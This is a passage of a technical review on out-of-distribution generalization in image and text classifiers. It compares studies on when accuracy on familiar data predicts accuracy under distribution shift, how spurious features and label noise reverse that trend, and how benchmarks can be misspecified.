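Researchers need many datasets as well as many models to find out how common each pattern is. In *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, Wenzel, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned more than 31,000 networks from nine architectures pretrained on ImageNet. They used 36 image datasets, grouped into ten tasks with shared labels. Training on one dataset and testing on another with the same labels gave 172 pairs of ID and OOD data. They also varied the augmentation of the training images, trained either the whole network or only its last layer, and used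 either the full training set or at most 10 or 100 images per class.

Their plots showed four typical patterns:

- **A rising line.** OOD accuracy increases with ID accuracy, as in the earlier studies.
- **A vertical line.** Models have nearly the same ID accuracy, usually close to 100%, but different OOD accuracies. Wenzel and colleagues attribute this to underspecification.
- **A flat line near zero.** Models differ in ID accuracy, but all fail on the OOD data.
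- **No clear trend.** The points form a cloud.

Wenzel and colleagues report that the rising line occurs on only some of the datasets and is not typical. A statistical analysis of their measurements was consistent with this. One underlying factor accounted for much of the variation in both ID and OOD accuracy, but a separate factor appeared only in the OOD measurements.

Wenzel and colleagues argue against the idea that a vertical line might mean the ID test is too easy to separate good networks from bad ones. If it did, they say, the better networks should do best on every OOD dataset, but the order seemed largely random from one pair of datasets to the next. Their argument assumes that a network good at one task is also good at others. It makes it unlikely that a general difference in quality explains the line, but it doesn't rule out noise from test images that resemble one another.

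They never saw a falling line and reported no trade-off between accuracy and robustness, so they concluded that raising ID accuracy is still a good way to raise OOD accuracy. They allowed that trade-offs may exist, but suspected these are uncommon unless someone chooses the test set to expose a weakness.

### Falling trends on Camelyon17

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found trends on Camelyon17 in which accuracy on shifted data fell as accuracy on familiar data rose. They took ten DenseNet-121 networks that the dataset's creators had trained with different random seeds. They retrained only the last layer of each network, from ten random starting points and for one to ten passes through the data. This gave 1,000 classifiers with standard training.

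They then repeated the retraining with a method designed to produce varied classifiers. Each run trained 24 last layers at once to minimize

total loss = classification loss + λ × diversity loss

The diversity loss is the dot product of two classifiers' gradients, summed over training images and pairs of classifiers. Each gradient describes how a classifier's top score responds to a small change in each feature. Classifiers that rely on the same features have similar gradients and a large dot product, so minimizing the loss pushes them to use different features. The team set λ to 10 because this gave a wide range of ID accuracies.

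Among standard classifiers built on the same network, the starting point made little difference. But training for more passes through the data tended to raise ID accuracy slightly and lower OOD accuracy, so the points sloped downward. This pattern appeared for nearly all ten networks, although ID accuracy varied so little that some plots need magnifying to show it.

The varied classifiers covered a much wider range, which made the slope obvious. For some networks, OOD accuracy rose with ID accuracy to a peak and then fell. Teney and colleagues interpret the peak as the point after which a classifier becomes too specialized to the training hospitals.

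In ODP-Bench, the agreement method's rank correlation on Camelyon17 is negative, which offers some independent support. If the agreement line slopes upward there, the negative correlation means models with higher ID accuracy tended to have lower OOD accuracy.

### The dispute over sampling models

Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed falling trends because they sampled models too narrowly. To show how this can happen, they kept only the standard classifiers trained for ten passes over the training data and put all ten networks on one plot. The falling trends disappeared, and the points formed a vertical line like the one Wenzel and colleagues had reported.

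A made-up example shows why. Suppose that training a last layer for ten passes instead of one changes its accuracy as follows.

| Network | After one pass: ID, OOD (%) | After ten passes: ID, OOD (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 96, 85 | 97, 82 |
| B | 96, 70 | 97, 67 |

Within each network, a one-point gain in ID accuracy comes with a three-point loss in OOD accuracy. A plot of only the ten-pass versions would not show this trade-off. It would show two models with 97% ID accuracy, one with much higher OOD accuracy than the other. Adding the one-pass versions wouldn't make the trade-off much clearer, because the 15-point difference in OOD accuracy between the networks is larger than the change within either of them.

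Testing many architectures doesn't necessarily solve the problem, since different architectures often rely on similar features. Selecting models by ID accuracy makes it worse. Teney and colleagues give the example of Spawrious, a benchmark whose creators tuned every method for ID accuracy and reported no correlation between ID and OOD accuracy. All the methods reached 98% to 99% on ID data, so a correlation would have been very hard to detect.

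This criticism applies only partly to Wenzel and colleagues. They varied the learning rate and the length of training, but they chose four combinations that included the best-performing models. However, they trained some networks on only ten images per class, which should have spread out the ID accuracies on many tasks. Their sample was therefore broader than a set of fully trained models with similar ID accuracy, though it could still have missed changes within individual training runs.

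Wenzel and colleagues found no falling trend across a large collection of models, while Teney and colleagues found one among classifiers that share a network. Both findings can be true of the same dataset. A buyer comparing finished models from different suppliers needs evidence like Wenzel's, and a developer deciding when to stop training needs evidence like Teney's.

The clearest evidence for the falling trend comes from classifiers trained with a special loss that made them differ from one another. Miller and colleagues' conjecture covers only standard training, and they had already excluded Camelyon17 from the shifts with a precise trend, so these classifiers don't refute it. They do show that classifiers built on a network's features can have higher OOD accuracy and lower ID accuracy than the ones standard training finds. The 1,000 standard classifiers are also weaker evidence than 1,000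 separately trained networks would be, because they use the features of only ten networks.

Teney and colleagues say they can't estimate how often falling trends occur. They also note that methods using extra knowledge about the Camelyon17 task exceed both the best ID and the best OOD accuracy in their experiments. The trade-off therefore depends on the features and how models are trained on them, and a better method can avoid it.

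### Five more datasets

Teney and colleagues repeated the comparison on five other datasets, which they say they chose without knowing what pattern to expect. They replaced the diversity method with standard training and several common alternatives, such as balancing the classes or blending pairs of training examples, and measured accuracy after every pass through the data.

| Task | Shift | Relation between ID and OOD performance |
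|---|---|---|
| Assigning abstracts of research papers to 172 categories | Different time period | Clear trade-off |
| Telling two types of birds apart (Waterbirds) | Link between bird and background reversed | Clear trade-off |
| Detecting toxic comments (CivilComments) | Worst-performing group of comments | Marked trade-off with full fine-tuning, minimal with only the last layer trained |
| Classifying yearbook portraits as male or female | Different time period | Mostly rising, with a small trade-off among the best models |
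| Predicting whether a patient will return to the hospital | Different time period | Mostly rising |

They count four of the five as showing an inverse pattern to some extent. The abstracts are the strongest case because the shift is an ordinary change over time. In Waterbirds, researchers combined birds with backgrounds to create a misleading link, so the result doesn't rule out that trade-offs may be rare in test sets not designed to expose them. Also, performance on Waterbirds and CivilComments is usually measured by accuracy on the worst group, which can fall while average OOD accuracy rises.

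Some of the trade-offs are between training methods. Balancing the classes changes what a model is trained to optimize, so comparing a balanced model with an ordinary one doesn't test whether standard models share a trend. The trade-off within a single training run is more relevant to that question. On the abstracts and Waterbirds, the training pass with the best ID accuracy often didn't have the best OOD performance, so stopping there would lose some robustness.

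### A bend caused by filtering

The way people select test images can bend a trend even if the models stay the same. ImageNet-A contains only pictures that one particular ResNet-50 had misclassified, taken from Flickr, the nature site iNaturalist and other sources.

Taori and colleagues found a sharp bend in the plot at that network's ImageNet accuracy. Less accurate models scored close to 0.5% on ImageNet-A, the rate expected from guessing among its 200 classes. Among more accurate models, each additional percentage point on ImageNet came with at least eight more on ImageNet-A. They therefore fitted a separate line on each side of the bend.

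Models tend to make similar mistakes, which helps explain this shape. A model weaker than the ResNet-50 seldom corrects the ResNet-50's mistakes, so it scores near zero on a test made entirely of them. Stronger models correct many of those mistakes, and their scores rise quickly. If the test's creators had filtered with a different network, the bend would presumably have been somewhere else.

A low score on a test that was filtered against existing models is a poor sign of how hard the task will be for later models. Swag, a test of commonsense inference, was filtered in this way. The best model at publication scored 59%, compared with 85% for a human expert. BERT, a language model released two months later, scored 86%.

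### Curves across subpopulations

Other curves arise when the shift changes the proportions of groups in the data. Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy on the Curve*, trained 500 models on each of six image datasets. In the usual setup, a majority group made up 90% of the training data and a minority group 10%, while the OOD test set contained equal shares. If M is accuracy on the majority and m is accuracy on the minority, then

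ID accuracy = 0.9M + 0.1m

OOD accuracy = 0.5M + 0.5m

According to these equations, if M rises by one point, ID accuracy rises as long as m falls by less than nine points, but OOD accuracy falls if m falls by more than one. The two accuracies therefore move in opposite directions when m falls by between one and nine points. For example, a model with M = 85% and m = 60% has 82.5% ID accuracy and 72.5% OOD accuracy, while one with M = 95% and m = 45% has 90% ID accuracy and 70% OOD accuracy.

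Three of the datasets had a spurious feature. In one, most cats were indoors and most dogs outdoors, so the minority was outdoor cats and indoor dogs. When Liang and colleagues plotted minority accuracy against majority accuracy, the models formed a curve they call a "moon shape". As majority accuracy rose, minority accuracy could fall at first, but after a turning point both rose together. The Camelyon17 curves have the opposite shape, with OOD accuracy first rising and then falling.

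The other three datasets had a rare group but no obvious spurious feature. Their curves were gentler and became straight on probit axes. The curves for datasets with a spurious feature stayed bent, so the choice of scale can't explain the bend.

The team tested whether the spurious feature causes the bend, using CIFAR-10 pictures of birds, planes, horses and cars. The models had to tell things that fly from things that stay on land, and the spurious feature was whether the picture showed an animal or a vehicle. The team varied how strongly this feature was linked to the correct answer while keeping 10,000 training pictures, with 5,000 in each class and 6,000 vehicles in total. A stronger link produced a more curved relation. This is better evidence than a comparison between datasets, because the type of picture and these totals stayed the same.

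The curve also appeared among models trained for the same number of passes, so it is not just a result of including models at different stages of training. It was also present among networks trained from scratch and with three methods intended to improve robustness. Its narrowness is surprising too. Choosing between two models at random for each picture, with adjustable odds, can give accuracies anywhere on the straight line between them, but the trained models stayed on the curve, well away from that line.

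OOD accuracy is still predictable on these datasets, but from a curve rather than a straight line. Estimating the curve from unlabeled data is harder, because models that rely on the same spurious feature share mistakes. Liang and colleagues found that the agreement method would consistently overestimate OOD performance in these cases, but it matched accuracy almost perfectly on the datasets without a spurious feature.

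### Looking inside the model

When many models have nearly the same ID accuracy, another measurement on ID data might still separate them. A network computes features for each picture just before its final layer, and the features of all the pictures in one class form a cloud of points. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) measured the shape of these clouds in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*.

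Their theory concerns how many dimensions a network needs to keep the classes separable, if it keeps only a random selection of directions. The number is

N = P × D / [Ψ × (1 + 1/R²)]

where P is the number of classes and R measures how spread out each cloud is relative to its center. D, the effective dimension, roughly measures how many directions the pictures of a class vary in. Ψ, the effective utility, is between 0 and 1 and is low when the network has squeezed the clouds more than it needs to. A smaller D makes the training classes easier to separate, but Chou and colleagues found that it also predicted worse performance on new classes. A low Ψ did the same. They suggest that such a network has specialized too much in the features that matter for its training classes.

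"OOD" means something different in most of these experiments than in the studies above. For example, the team took networks trained on CIFAR-10, fitted a new last layer with CIFAR-100 labels, and tested them on the different objects in CIFAR-100. The results therefore measure how useful the features are for another task, not how well a finished classifier performs on shifted data. When the team tested the original classifiers on corrupted pictures of the same classes, ID accuracy was the best predictor, though not always a reliable one.

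Chou and colleagues also examined 20 architectures for which the PyTorch library offers two sets of ImageNet weights. The newer weights always have higher ImageNet accuracy. For a small RegNet, they raise ImageNet accuracy from 78.0% to 80.9% but lower accuracy on a dataset of car models from 53.9% to 40.6%. Chou and colleagues compared the two sets on nine other datasets. For the 14 architectures in their results table, choosing the weights with higher D and Ψ gave the better result in 92 of 126 comparisons (73%), while choosing by ImageNet accuracy did so in 40 (32%).

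The advantage of the geometry is smaller than it looks, because choosing by the geometry meant choosing the older weights for 13 of the 14 architectures. Always choosing the older weights would have been right in 85 comparisons, or 67%. For the largest vision transformer, the geometry was right on only one of nine datasets. The experiment is strong evidence against choosing by ImageNet accuracy here, but much weaker evidence that the geometry can identify the better model in a new situation.

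*One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 56 models on the separate task of recognizing unfamiliar inputs, and found that performance rose with ID accuracy up to a point and then declined slightly.

### Choosing a model by ID accuracy

ID accuracy is still a sensible starting point when nothing else is available. Wenzel and colleagues compared it with other ID measurements, including calibration and resistance to adversarial attacks, and found that it predicted OOD accuracy best. The nine architectures ranked in the same order by average error across tasks on ID and OOD data, apart from ties. DeiT had the lowest error on both (10.1% ID and 36.4% OOD), and DenseNet had the highest (14.5% and 44.3%). But an average over many tasks is weak evidence about a particular hospital.

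Wenzel and colleagues found that accuracy on other shifted datasets for the same task predicted OOD accuracy better than ID accuracy did. A developer with slides from several hospitals could therefore keep one hospital out of training and compare models on its slides. Artificially corrupted images were a poor substitute, because accuracy on them added little to what ID accuracy already showed.

Developers should also consider the third source in deciding when to stop training. If they keep only the version of each model with the best ID accuracy, they may discard versions with better OOD accuracy before comparing the models. Where spurious features are likely, Liang and colleagues recommend plotting minority accuracy against majority accuracy for all the candidates. The plot shows whether the candidates are in the range where improving one group's accuracy lowers the other's.

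Even a small labeled sample from the new source can prevent the worst mistakes. For instance, 200 independent examples are easily enough to distinguish a model with 50% accuracy from one with 95%. On data like Camelyon17, those examples should come from as many slides as possible, since 200 patches from one slide mostly test how a model handles that slide.

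## How spurious features and label noise reverse the trend

On Waterbirds, one of the datasets with a falling trend, the background helps models on familiar data but misleads them after the shift. A small calculation shows how such a feature can reverse the trend, and how much its link with the label must weaken before this happens.

### Cows, camels and backgrounds

Suppose a model has to tell cows from camels. In 90% of the training pictures the animal stands in front of its usual background, grass for cows and sand for camels. Model A ignores the background and is right 85% of the time whatever it is. Model B uses both the animal and the background. It is right on 98% of pictures with the usual background, but on only 50% of the rest, where the two cues conflict. If q is the share of pictures with the usual background, then

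accuracy of B = 98% × q + 50% × (1 − q)

| Share of pictures with the usual background | Model A (%) | Model B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% (training data) | 85 | 93.2 |
| 80% | 85 | 88.4 |
| 73% | 85 | 85.0 |
| 50% | 85 | 74.0 |
| 10% (link reversed) | 85 | 54.8 |

Model B is 8 points better on familiar data and 30 points worse when the link is reversed, so a line through the two models slopes downward. Standard training favors Model B because that model makes fewer errors on the training pictures.

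A simulation in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also shows the trend reversing as the link between a spurious feature and the label gets stronger. The label depended on a shape, and a color agreed with the label with probability p in training and 1 − p in the shifted data. As p rose from 0.5 to 0.98, the accuracy of a model with standard training rose toward 99% on the training data and fell to 14% on the shifted data. A model that used only the shape stayed near 85% on both.

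The middle rows of the table show that the background's reliability can fall from 90% to 73% before Model B loses its lead on shifted data. At 80%, Model B is still the better model and the trend still rises. A spurious feature therefore doesn't break the trend merely by getting weaker.

The slope also depends on how the models differ. Suppose Model C relies on the background as Model B does but is worse at recognizing animals, with 95% accuracy on usual backgrounds and 35% on unusual ones. It scores 89% on familiar data and 41% when the link is reversed. Models B and C lie on a rising line, even though the background badly misleads both. The falling trend appears only when the testbed includes models that rely on the background to different degrees.

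### A theorem for linear regression

Teney and colleagues prove that the same trade-off can arise in linear regression, where a model predicts a number y from two kinds of feature:

y = γᵀx_inv + noise

x_spu = y + α × noise

The same weights γ relate the invariant features, x_inv, to y in both ID and OOD data. Each spurious feature is a copy of y with added noise, and the size of that noise, α, differs between ID and OOD data. The noise terms are independent and symmetric, with a mean of zero and no heavy tails. The regression uses a chosen subset of the features, with the best weights for the ID distribution. A further assumption excludes features that would always get a weight of zero.

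Under these assumptions, adding another spurious feature lowers the squared error on ID data but raises it on OOD data if α² differs enough between the two.

In the ID half of the proof, the regression can give the new feature zero weight, so adding the feature can't make the best fit worse, and because it carries new information, the fit improves. For the OOD half, Teney and colleagues split the OOD error into the error of the best weights for OOD data and the extra error from using the ID weights instead. The new feature lowers the first part but adds a term to the second that grows with the square of the change in α². Once this term outweighs the other changes, the total OOD error rises.

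The simplest case has one invariant feature, which predicts y with an error variance of 1, and one spurious feature whose noise also has variance 1 in training. With γ = 1, the regression gives each feature a weight of one half, and the ID error falls from 1 to 0.5. The OOD error is

0.25 + 0.25 × (noise variance after the shift)

This exceeds 1, the error without the spurious feature, only if the noise variance more than triples. At a variance of 2 the error is 0.75, so the feature still helps, but at a variance of 9 the error is 2.5. As with the backgrounds, a moderate loss of reliability doesn't make the feature harmful. A large increase in noise does the same damage as reversing the feature's meaning.

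The theorem compares two hand-picked sets of features, so it proves that a trade-off is possible but doesn't show how often ordinary training produces one. It concerns squared error, though Teney and colleagues say it also holds for classification.

### Fitting wrong labels

A model relies on a spurious feature because the feature helps on familiar data. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes how a model can also come to depend on nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the task and never helped at all.

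Suppose a few cow pictures in the training set are labeled "camel" by mistake. Nothing about the animal explains those labels, so a model that fits every training label must use accidental details of the mislabeled pictures. Large networks often fit every label, including the wrong ones.

On familiar data this does little harm, because the nuisance features vary at random and their contributions mostly cancel. Suppose a linear classifier gives 100 nuisance features a weight of 0.05 each. If each feature has a variance of 0.1, together they typically move the classifier's score (the weighted total) up or down by about 0.16, so an example with a score of 1 stays well above zero. But if a shift lowers each of these features by 0.25, the score falls by 1.25 and the prediction changes from positive to negative. With 200 such features, the score would fall by 2.5, while the typical variation on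 familiar data would rise only to 0.22.

Sanyal and colleagues prove that fitting noisy labels can create such weights when only one feature is informative. In their setting, training picks the linear model with the smallest sum of squared weights among those that fit every label exactly. With high probability, the largest nuisance weight is at least proportional to the size of the weights needed to reproduce the pattern of label errors from nuisance features alone. With clean labels there are no errors to reproduce, so this lower bound is zero. The proof covers only this type of solution, and they leave open which other training methods reduce or worsen the problem.

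### A lower bound on the damage

Their main theorem starts from a trained linear classifier and asks when a shift will make it fail. The correct label depends only on signal features, which the shift leaves alone. The shift adds an independent random amount to each nuisance feature i, with mean νᵢ and a spread controlled by σ. Let k be the number of nuisance features to which the classifier gives a nonzero weight ŵᵢ. The theorem has three conditions:

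1. Each of these k weights has an absolute value between τ and M.
2. The shift points against the weights on average, so that −Σŵᵢνᵢ is at least γ × Σ|ŵᵢ| for some positive γ.
3. No example classified as positive has a score above s, where s is at most τγk.

Each of those examples then gets a negative score after the shift with probability at least 1 − e^(−Γ), where

Γ = k(τγ − s/k)² / (2σ²M²)

In the example above, τ and M are both 0.05, γ is 0.25 and s is 1. If σ is 0.3, the probability is at least 75% with 100 nuisance features and almost 100% with 200. With fewer than 80, the third condition fails, so the theorem guarantees nothing.

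The bound applies to only one side of the decision boundary. A shift that turns positive scores negative also lowers scores that were already negative, and those predictions remain correct, so accuracy on a test with equal numbers of each class would end up near 50%. Sanyal and colleagues extend the result to mixtures of shifts that push scores in both directions, and to classifiers that give some examples high scores.

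The second condition is the hardest to meet in practice. They argue that a shift will almost never be exactly perpendicular to the weights, and that a slight deviation from perpendicular is enough, but the size of the deviation matters. If each of the 100 features moved by 0.25 in a random direction, the typical change in the score would be about 0.13, a tenth of the change under the aligned shift and less than the ordinary variation on familiar data. This is why the Gaussian model of Miller and colleagues, in which the shift has a random direction, produces a rising line. Label noise makes a classifier vulnerable, but the trend reverses only if something also aligns the shift with the classifier's weights.

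### Simulations, colored digits and satellite images

Sanyal and colleagues built that alignment into their simulation. One of the data's 300 features was informative, and the standard training set had 300 examples with 20% of the labels flipped. The models were logistic regressions with a penalty that favors zero weights. For each model, the team shifted the nuisance features by an average of 0.25 in the direction opposite to the signs of that model's weights.

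With clean labels, ID and OOD accuracy rose together along a line. As the share of wrong labels grew, the relation became nearly inverse. The team also varied the angle between the shift and the worst direction. With noisy labels, the trend was inverse below 45 degrees and gradually became positive toward 90 degrees, while with clean labels it was positive at every angle. The shift depended on the model, so the models didn't share an OOD test set as they do in an ordinary testbed. The simulation is a good check of the theorem, but it doesn't show how often a real shift would point close to the worst direction.

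The image experiments used shared test sets, including Colored MNIST, in which the task is to tell whether a handwritten digit is below five and the digit's color is linked to the answer. The color was tied to the label for 35% of the digits in one training source, 70% in another and 10% in the test data. Sanyal and colleagues trained small networks with widths from 16 to 2,048 until each fitted every training label. With little label noise, networks with higher ID accuracy tended to have higher OOD accuracy, but with more noise they tended to have lower OOD accuracy.

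For a more realistic test, they used a version of the FMoW satellite images with five land-use labels. In 90% of the training images, the label followed a fixed pairing with the region of the world, so region was a spurious feature. The OOD data was the standard FMoW test set of later images, without the artificial pairing. They fine-tuned about 400 networks pretrained on ImageNet, varying the design, width, learning rate and weight decay. In the noisy versions, they added label noise with probability 0.5.

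| Link between region and label | Training labels | Models included | Relation between ID and OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Clean | Fitted every label | Positive |
| Yes | Noisy | Fitted every label | Inverse |
| Yes | Noisy | Did not fit every label | Positive, but weaker |
| No | Noisy | Noisy-label comparison | Almost none |

On these images, the trend reversed only when the spurious link, the wrong labels and the complete fit occurred together. The third row includes models whose training was stopped early, that had stronger regularization or that were narrower, so a developer with noisy labels has some ways to avoid the problem. But a noise rate of one half is extreme, and the comparison can't show whether the few percent of errors in an ordinary dataset would have a noticeable effect.

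The trend can reverse without wrong labels. In the cow and camel example every label is correct, and Teney and colleagues found trade-offs on real datasets without adding any noise. Sanyal and colleagues found that a spurious feature alone was not enough, but that finding applies to the particular links and shifts they tested.

### Why more data can make it worse

In the CIFAR-10 experiments, training on more data from the same source moved models up the line, raising both ID and OOD accuracy. The simulation by Sanyal and colleagues gave the same result with clean labels, but with noisy labels, larger training sets raised ID accuracy and lowered OOD accuracy.

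The trend reverses because the number of wrong labels grows with the dataset. At a noise rate of 20%, about 60 of 300 examples are mislabeled, compared with about 600 of 3,000. To fit more wrong labels, the classifier uses more nuisance features and gives those features larger weights. The extra examples also help it learn the informative feature, which raises its ID accuracy. Stronger regularization raised accuracy on both ID and shifted data, but at every strength the models trained on larger noisy datasets did noticeably worse on shifted data.

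This effect must eventually stop in a model of fixed size. With enough examples, a linear classifier with 300 features can no longer fit all the random label errors. The errors begin to average out, and the classifier's nuisance weights should shrink. A large neural network can fit far more wrong labels before it reaches that point, so the risk is greatest for models that are large relative to their training data and are trained until they fit all of it.

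Spurious features persist in larger datasets because, as Teney and colleagues point out, more samples from a distribution don't remove its biases. If nine in ten cows stand on grass in a thousand pictures, about the same share will in a million pictures from the same distribution.

Data with a different bias can help. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) used three sources of colored digits, two with a strong link between color and label and one with the link reversed. Ordinary methods did well on the first two and poorly on the third. Adding a fourth source with a weaker link in the usual direction still left accuracy on the worst source far from the median, but adding one with a reversed link brought it much closer. This was partly because the reversed link was no longer new to the models, so the shift was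 smaller.

### Which shifts expose a spurious feature

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, built DomainBed, a suite of seven datasets that each combine several sources. They compared nine algorithms under the same conditions and found that standard training, carefully implemented, performed as well as the state of the art on all seven. This result raised the question of whether benchmarks contain harmful spurious features, because either the methods designed to deal with such features don't work or the datasets don't contain the problem.

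Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue for the second explanation in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal a model's reliance on spurious features, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. Three of the same researchers, Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo (2024), described the central condition in words in an earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*. The link between the label and the features that don't cause it must be reversed in the OOD data or have a sufficiently lower signal-to-noise ratio there.

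In the examples above, reversing the backgrounds is the first case and tripling the noise in the regression is the second. "Sufficiently" refers to a threshold like the 73% in the table. Past that threshold, relying on the feature raises ID accuracy but lowers OOD accuracy, so models that rely on it to different degrees no longer form a rising line. Until that threshold is reached, relying on the feature improves both.

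Suppose a benchmark's OOD pictures have the usual background 80% of the time. Model B beats Model A by 3.4 points there, and a developer would conclude that it is the more robust of the two. Yet it would lose to Model A by 30 points if the link were reversed. Salaudeen and colleagues call a benchmark of this kind misspecified, because a model can use every correlation in the training data and still do well on it. (Teney and colleagues use the same word for something else, a training objective that conflicts with OOD accuracy.)

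Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an account of this work, describes a model that researchers trained to find collapsed lungs in chest images. The model learned to look for chest tubes, which doctors insert after making the diagnosis. If such a model were tested at a second hospital where most patients with a collapsed lung had also been treated, the tube would still be a useful clue, and higher ID accuracy would probably go with higher accuracy at the new hospital. The test would not reveal that the model misses untreated patients, who are the ones who need a diagnosis.

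### The audit of DomainBed and WILDS

Salaudeen and colleagues then examined datasets from DomainBed and from WILDS, a collection of realistic shifts that includes FMoW and Camelyon17. Most of the leading datasets still showed accuracy on the line. The researchers classify these as misspecified for testing robustness to spurious features, and found only a few that were well specified. They also applied their framework to CivilComments, a set of online comments, and found that spurious correlations are a concern in text as well as images.

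They recommend that researchers who want to test for this problem choose benchmarks without a strong line. They also advise against averaging results over many datasets, since this can hide the few that are informative. For new benchmarks, they suggest looking for natural interventions, which are events, such as a pandemic, that change how features relate to labels without anyone designing the change. Colored MNIST was built to meet the condition, but its colors are artificial, so success on it is weak evidence about real data.

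By this standard, FMoW would be a poor test of reliance on spurious features, because OOD accuracy on it closely follows ID accuracy. It is still good evidence of how a land-use classifier performs on images a few years newer than its training images.

The presence or absence of a line does not reliably show whether a spurious feature is doing harm. A dataset can lack a line for reasons unrelated to spurious features, such as the near-duplicate test images that may add to the scatter on Camelyon17. A line can also persist when a spurious feature does serious harm, as with Models B and C. This is a real possibility in ordinary testbeds because image models share many of their mistakes. An auditor would need to include some models known to ignore the suspected feature, like Model A, before treating a rising line as a sign that the feature is harmless on that dataset.

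### Rare in practice or missing from the tests

Other researchers draw the opposite lesson from the same plots. If models that do better on familiar data also do better on new photographs and later satellite images, features that help on familiar data and hurt elsewhere may be rare. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, describe this as the common interpretation but dispute it, arguing that a rising overall trend can hide groups of examples with a different one. The strongest support for the common interpretation comes from Wenzel and colleagues, who found no falling trend in 172 pairs of datasets. Teney and colleagues, however, searched published results and found inverse trends that had received little attention, including on three benchmarks where models judge how two sentences are logically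 related. Those test sets involve severe shifts, so they don't show that such trends are common in ordinary use.

The two camps are partly answering different questions. One is whether a benchmark can detect reliance on a misleading feature, and the other is how often people who use models encounter such a feature. FMoW can be useful evidence on the second question even if it is a bad test for the first. Good results on it don't prove that a model has no harmful shortcuts, and a lack of improvement there is not a good reason to reject a method for removing them. Nor can benchmarks that researchers selected for having harmful shifts be used to estimate how common those shifts are.

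Finding out how often each result occurs would require a sample of real deployments that were not chosen to show either one. *OoD Bench* (2022) could help measure the shifts in that sample. For any labeled dataset, it estimates correlation shift, in which the link between features and labels changes, and diversity shift, in which the new data contain features that were absent from training. If correlation shifts were small in most deployments, the optimistic reading would be much more convincing. If they were often large and standard models still followed a line, this might be because all the models share the same shortcuts.

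To separate these possibilities, researchers could balance the training data so that a suspected feature no longer predicts the label, retrain the models, and test them on naturally collected data from a new source. A drop in OOD accuracy would mean the feature had been helping there, even if it looks irrelevant to a person, while a rise would mean it had been doing harm that wasn't visible from the line. The balanced training set would have to be as large and varied as the original, since otherwise the change in accuracy could be due to the loss of data.

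Some evidence suggests that OOD scores do not consistently reflect how much a model relies on particular shortcuts. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) compared question-answering models' scores on OOD datasets with the models' reliance on shortcuts documented in earlier work. The datasets differed widely in how well they reflected robustness to those shortcuts.

A hospital can check for a harmful feature without knowing how common such features are, but someone has to suspect the feature first. If the hospital suspects chest tubes, it can mark which of its labeled images show one and measure the model's accuracy on sick patients with and without a tube. Model B's two accuracies, 98% and 50%, similarly show its weakness and are enough to calculate its score for any mix of backgrounds.

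## Subsets of test data that run against the overall trend

A hospital that doesn't suspect any particular feature can instead use the models' answers to look for examples on which the better models do worse. Such examples can exist even when the overall trend rises. In the invented results below, three models classify 1,000 pictures from new wildlife cameras.

| Pictures | Number | Model with 80% ID accuracy (% right) | Model with 85% ID accuracy (% right) | Model with 90% ID accuracy (% right) |
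|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 600 | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| Blurred | 300 | 50 | 65 | 80 |
| Misleading background | 100 | 60 | 50 | 40 |
| All | 1,000 | 78 | 81.5 | 85 |

Accuracy on the whole test set rises by seven points from the weakest model to the strongest. On the 100 pictures with a misleading background, it falls by 20 points, but these pictures are a tenth of the set, so they reduce the overall gain by two points.

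### One picture at a time

Kaplun, Ghosh and colleagues (2022), in *Deconstructing Distributions*, took this idea to its limit by studying single pictures. They trained the same network design many times, tested it at many stages of training, and worked out how often networks of a given overall accuracy got a particular picture right. They call the resulting curve the picture's accuracy profile, and they distinguish four types:

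- **Easy:** even weak models get the picture right.
- **Hard:** even strong models get it wrong.
- **Compatible:** the chance of a right answer closely follows overall accuracy.
- **Non-monotone:** the chance of a right answer falls over some range as overall accuracy rises.

To identify the last type, non-monotone pictures, they score each picture by adding up all the falls in its profile. If the chance of a right answer climbs from 30% to 80%, drops to 50% and then climbs to 90%, the score is 0.3. They count a picture as non-monotone if its score is above 0.1.

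Wrong or ambiguous labels account for some but not all non-monotone pictures. One picture labeled "Dalmatian" also contains a soccer ball that only the more accurate models recognize, which leads them away from the expected answer. Non-monotone pictures also occur in the ordinary test sets of ImageNet and CIFAR-10, where there is no deliberate shift. They contradict the skill-and-difficulty explanation of the linear trend, in which a more skilled model is more likely to be right on every picture.

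Kaplun and colleagues then built a test set of these pictures, CIFAR-10-Neg. They started with the CINIC-10 test images and kept those that a CLIP model fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 classified correctly, which should remove most wrong labels. They scored the remaining images with several ResNet-18 networks and took the 100 most non-monotone pictures from each of the ten classes. As CIFAR-10 accuracy rose from 60% to 80%, accuracy on these 1,000 pictures fell by about 20 points. DenseNet-121 networks, which were not used to select the pictures, showed the same fall. A typical ResNet reaches 93% on CIFAR-10, so the result is about fairly weak models.

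For networks pretrained on ImageNet, by contrast, accuracy on CIFAR-10-Neg rose with accuracy on CIFAR-10. Pretraining also removed almost all the non-monotone profiles in the ordinary CIFAR-10 test set. Accuracy on CIFAR-10-Neg also rose for CLIP models, but this is less informative because the way CIFAR-10-Neg was selected guaranteed that the fully fine-tuned CLIP model would score 100% on it.

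### How OODSelect works

CIFAR-10-Neg contains only the most extreme pictures from a larger collection. In their 2025 paper on aggregation, Salaudeen and colleagues asked how much of a standard OOD test set can run against the trend. Their method, OODSelect, searches for a subset of a chosen size on which OOD accuracy falls as ID accuracy rises.

1. Train N models on the ID data and take the probit of each model's ID accuracy.
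2. Test every model on every OOD example. Record the results in a matrix Z with one row per model and one column per example, where Zᵢⱼ is 1 if model i gets example j right and 0 if it doesn't.
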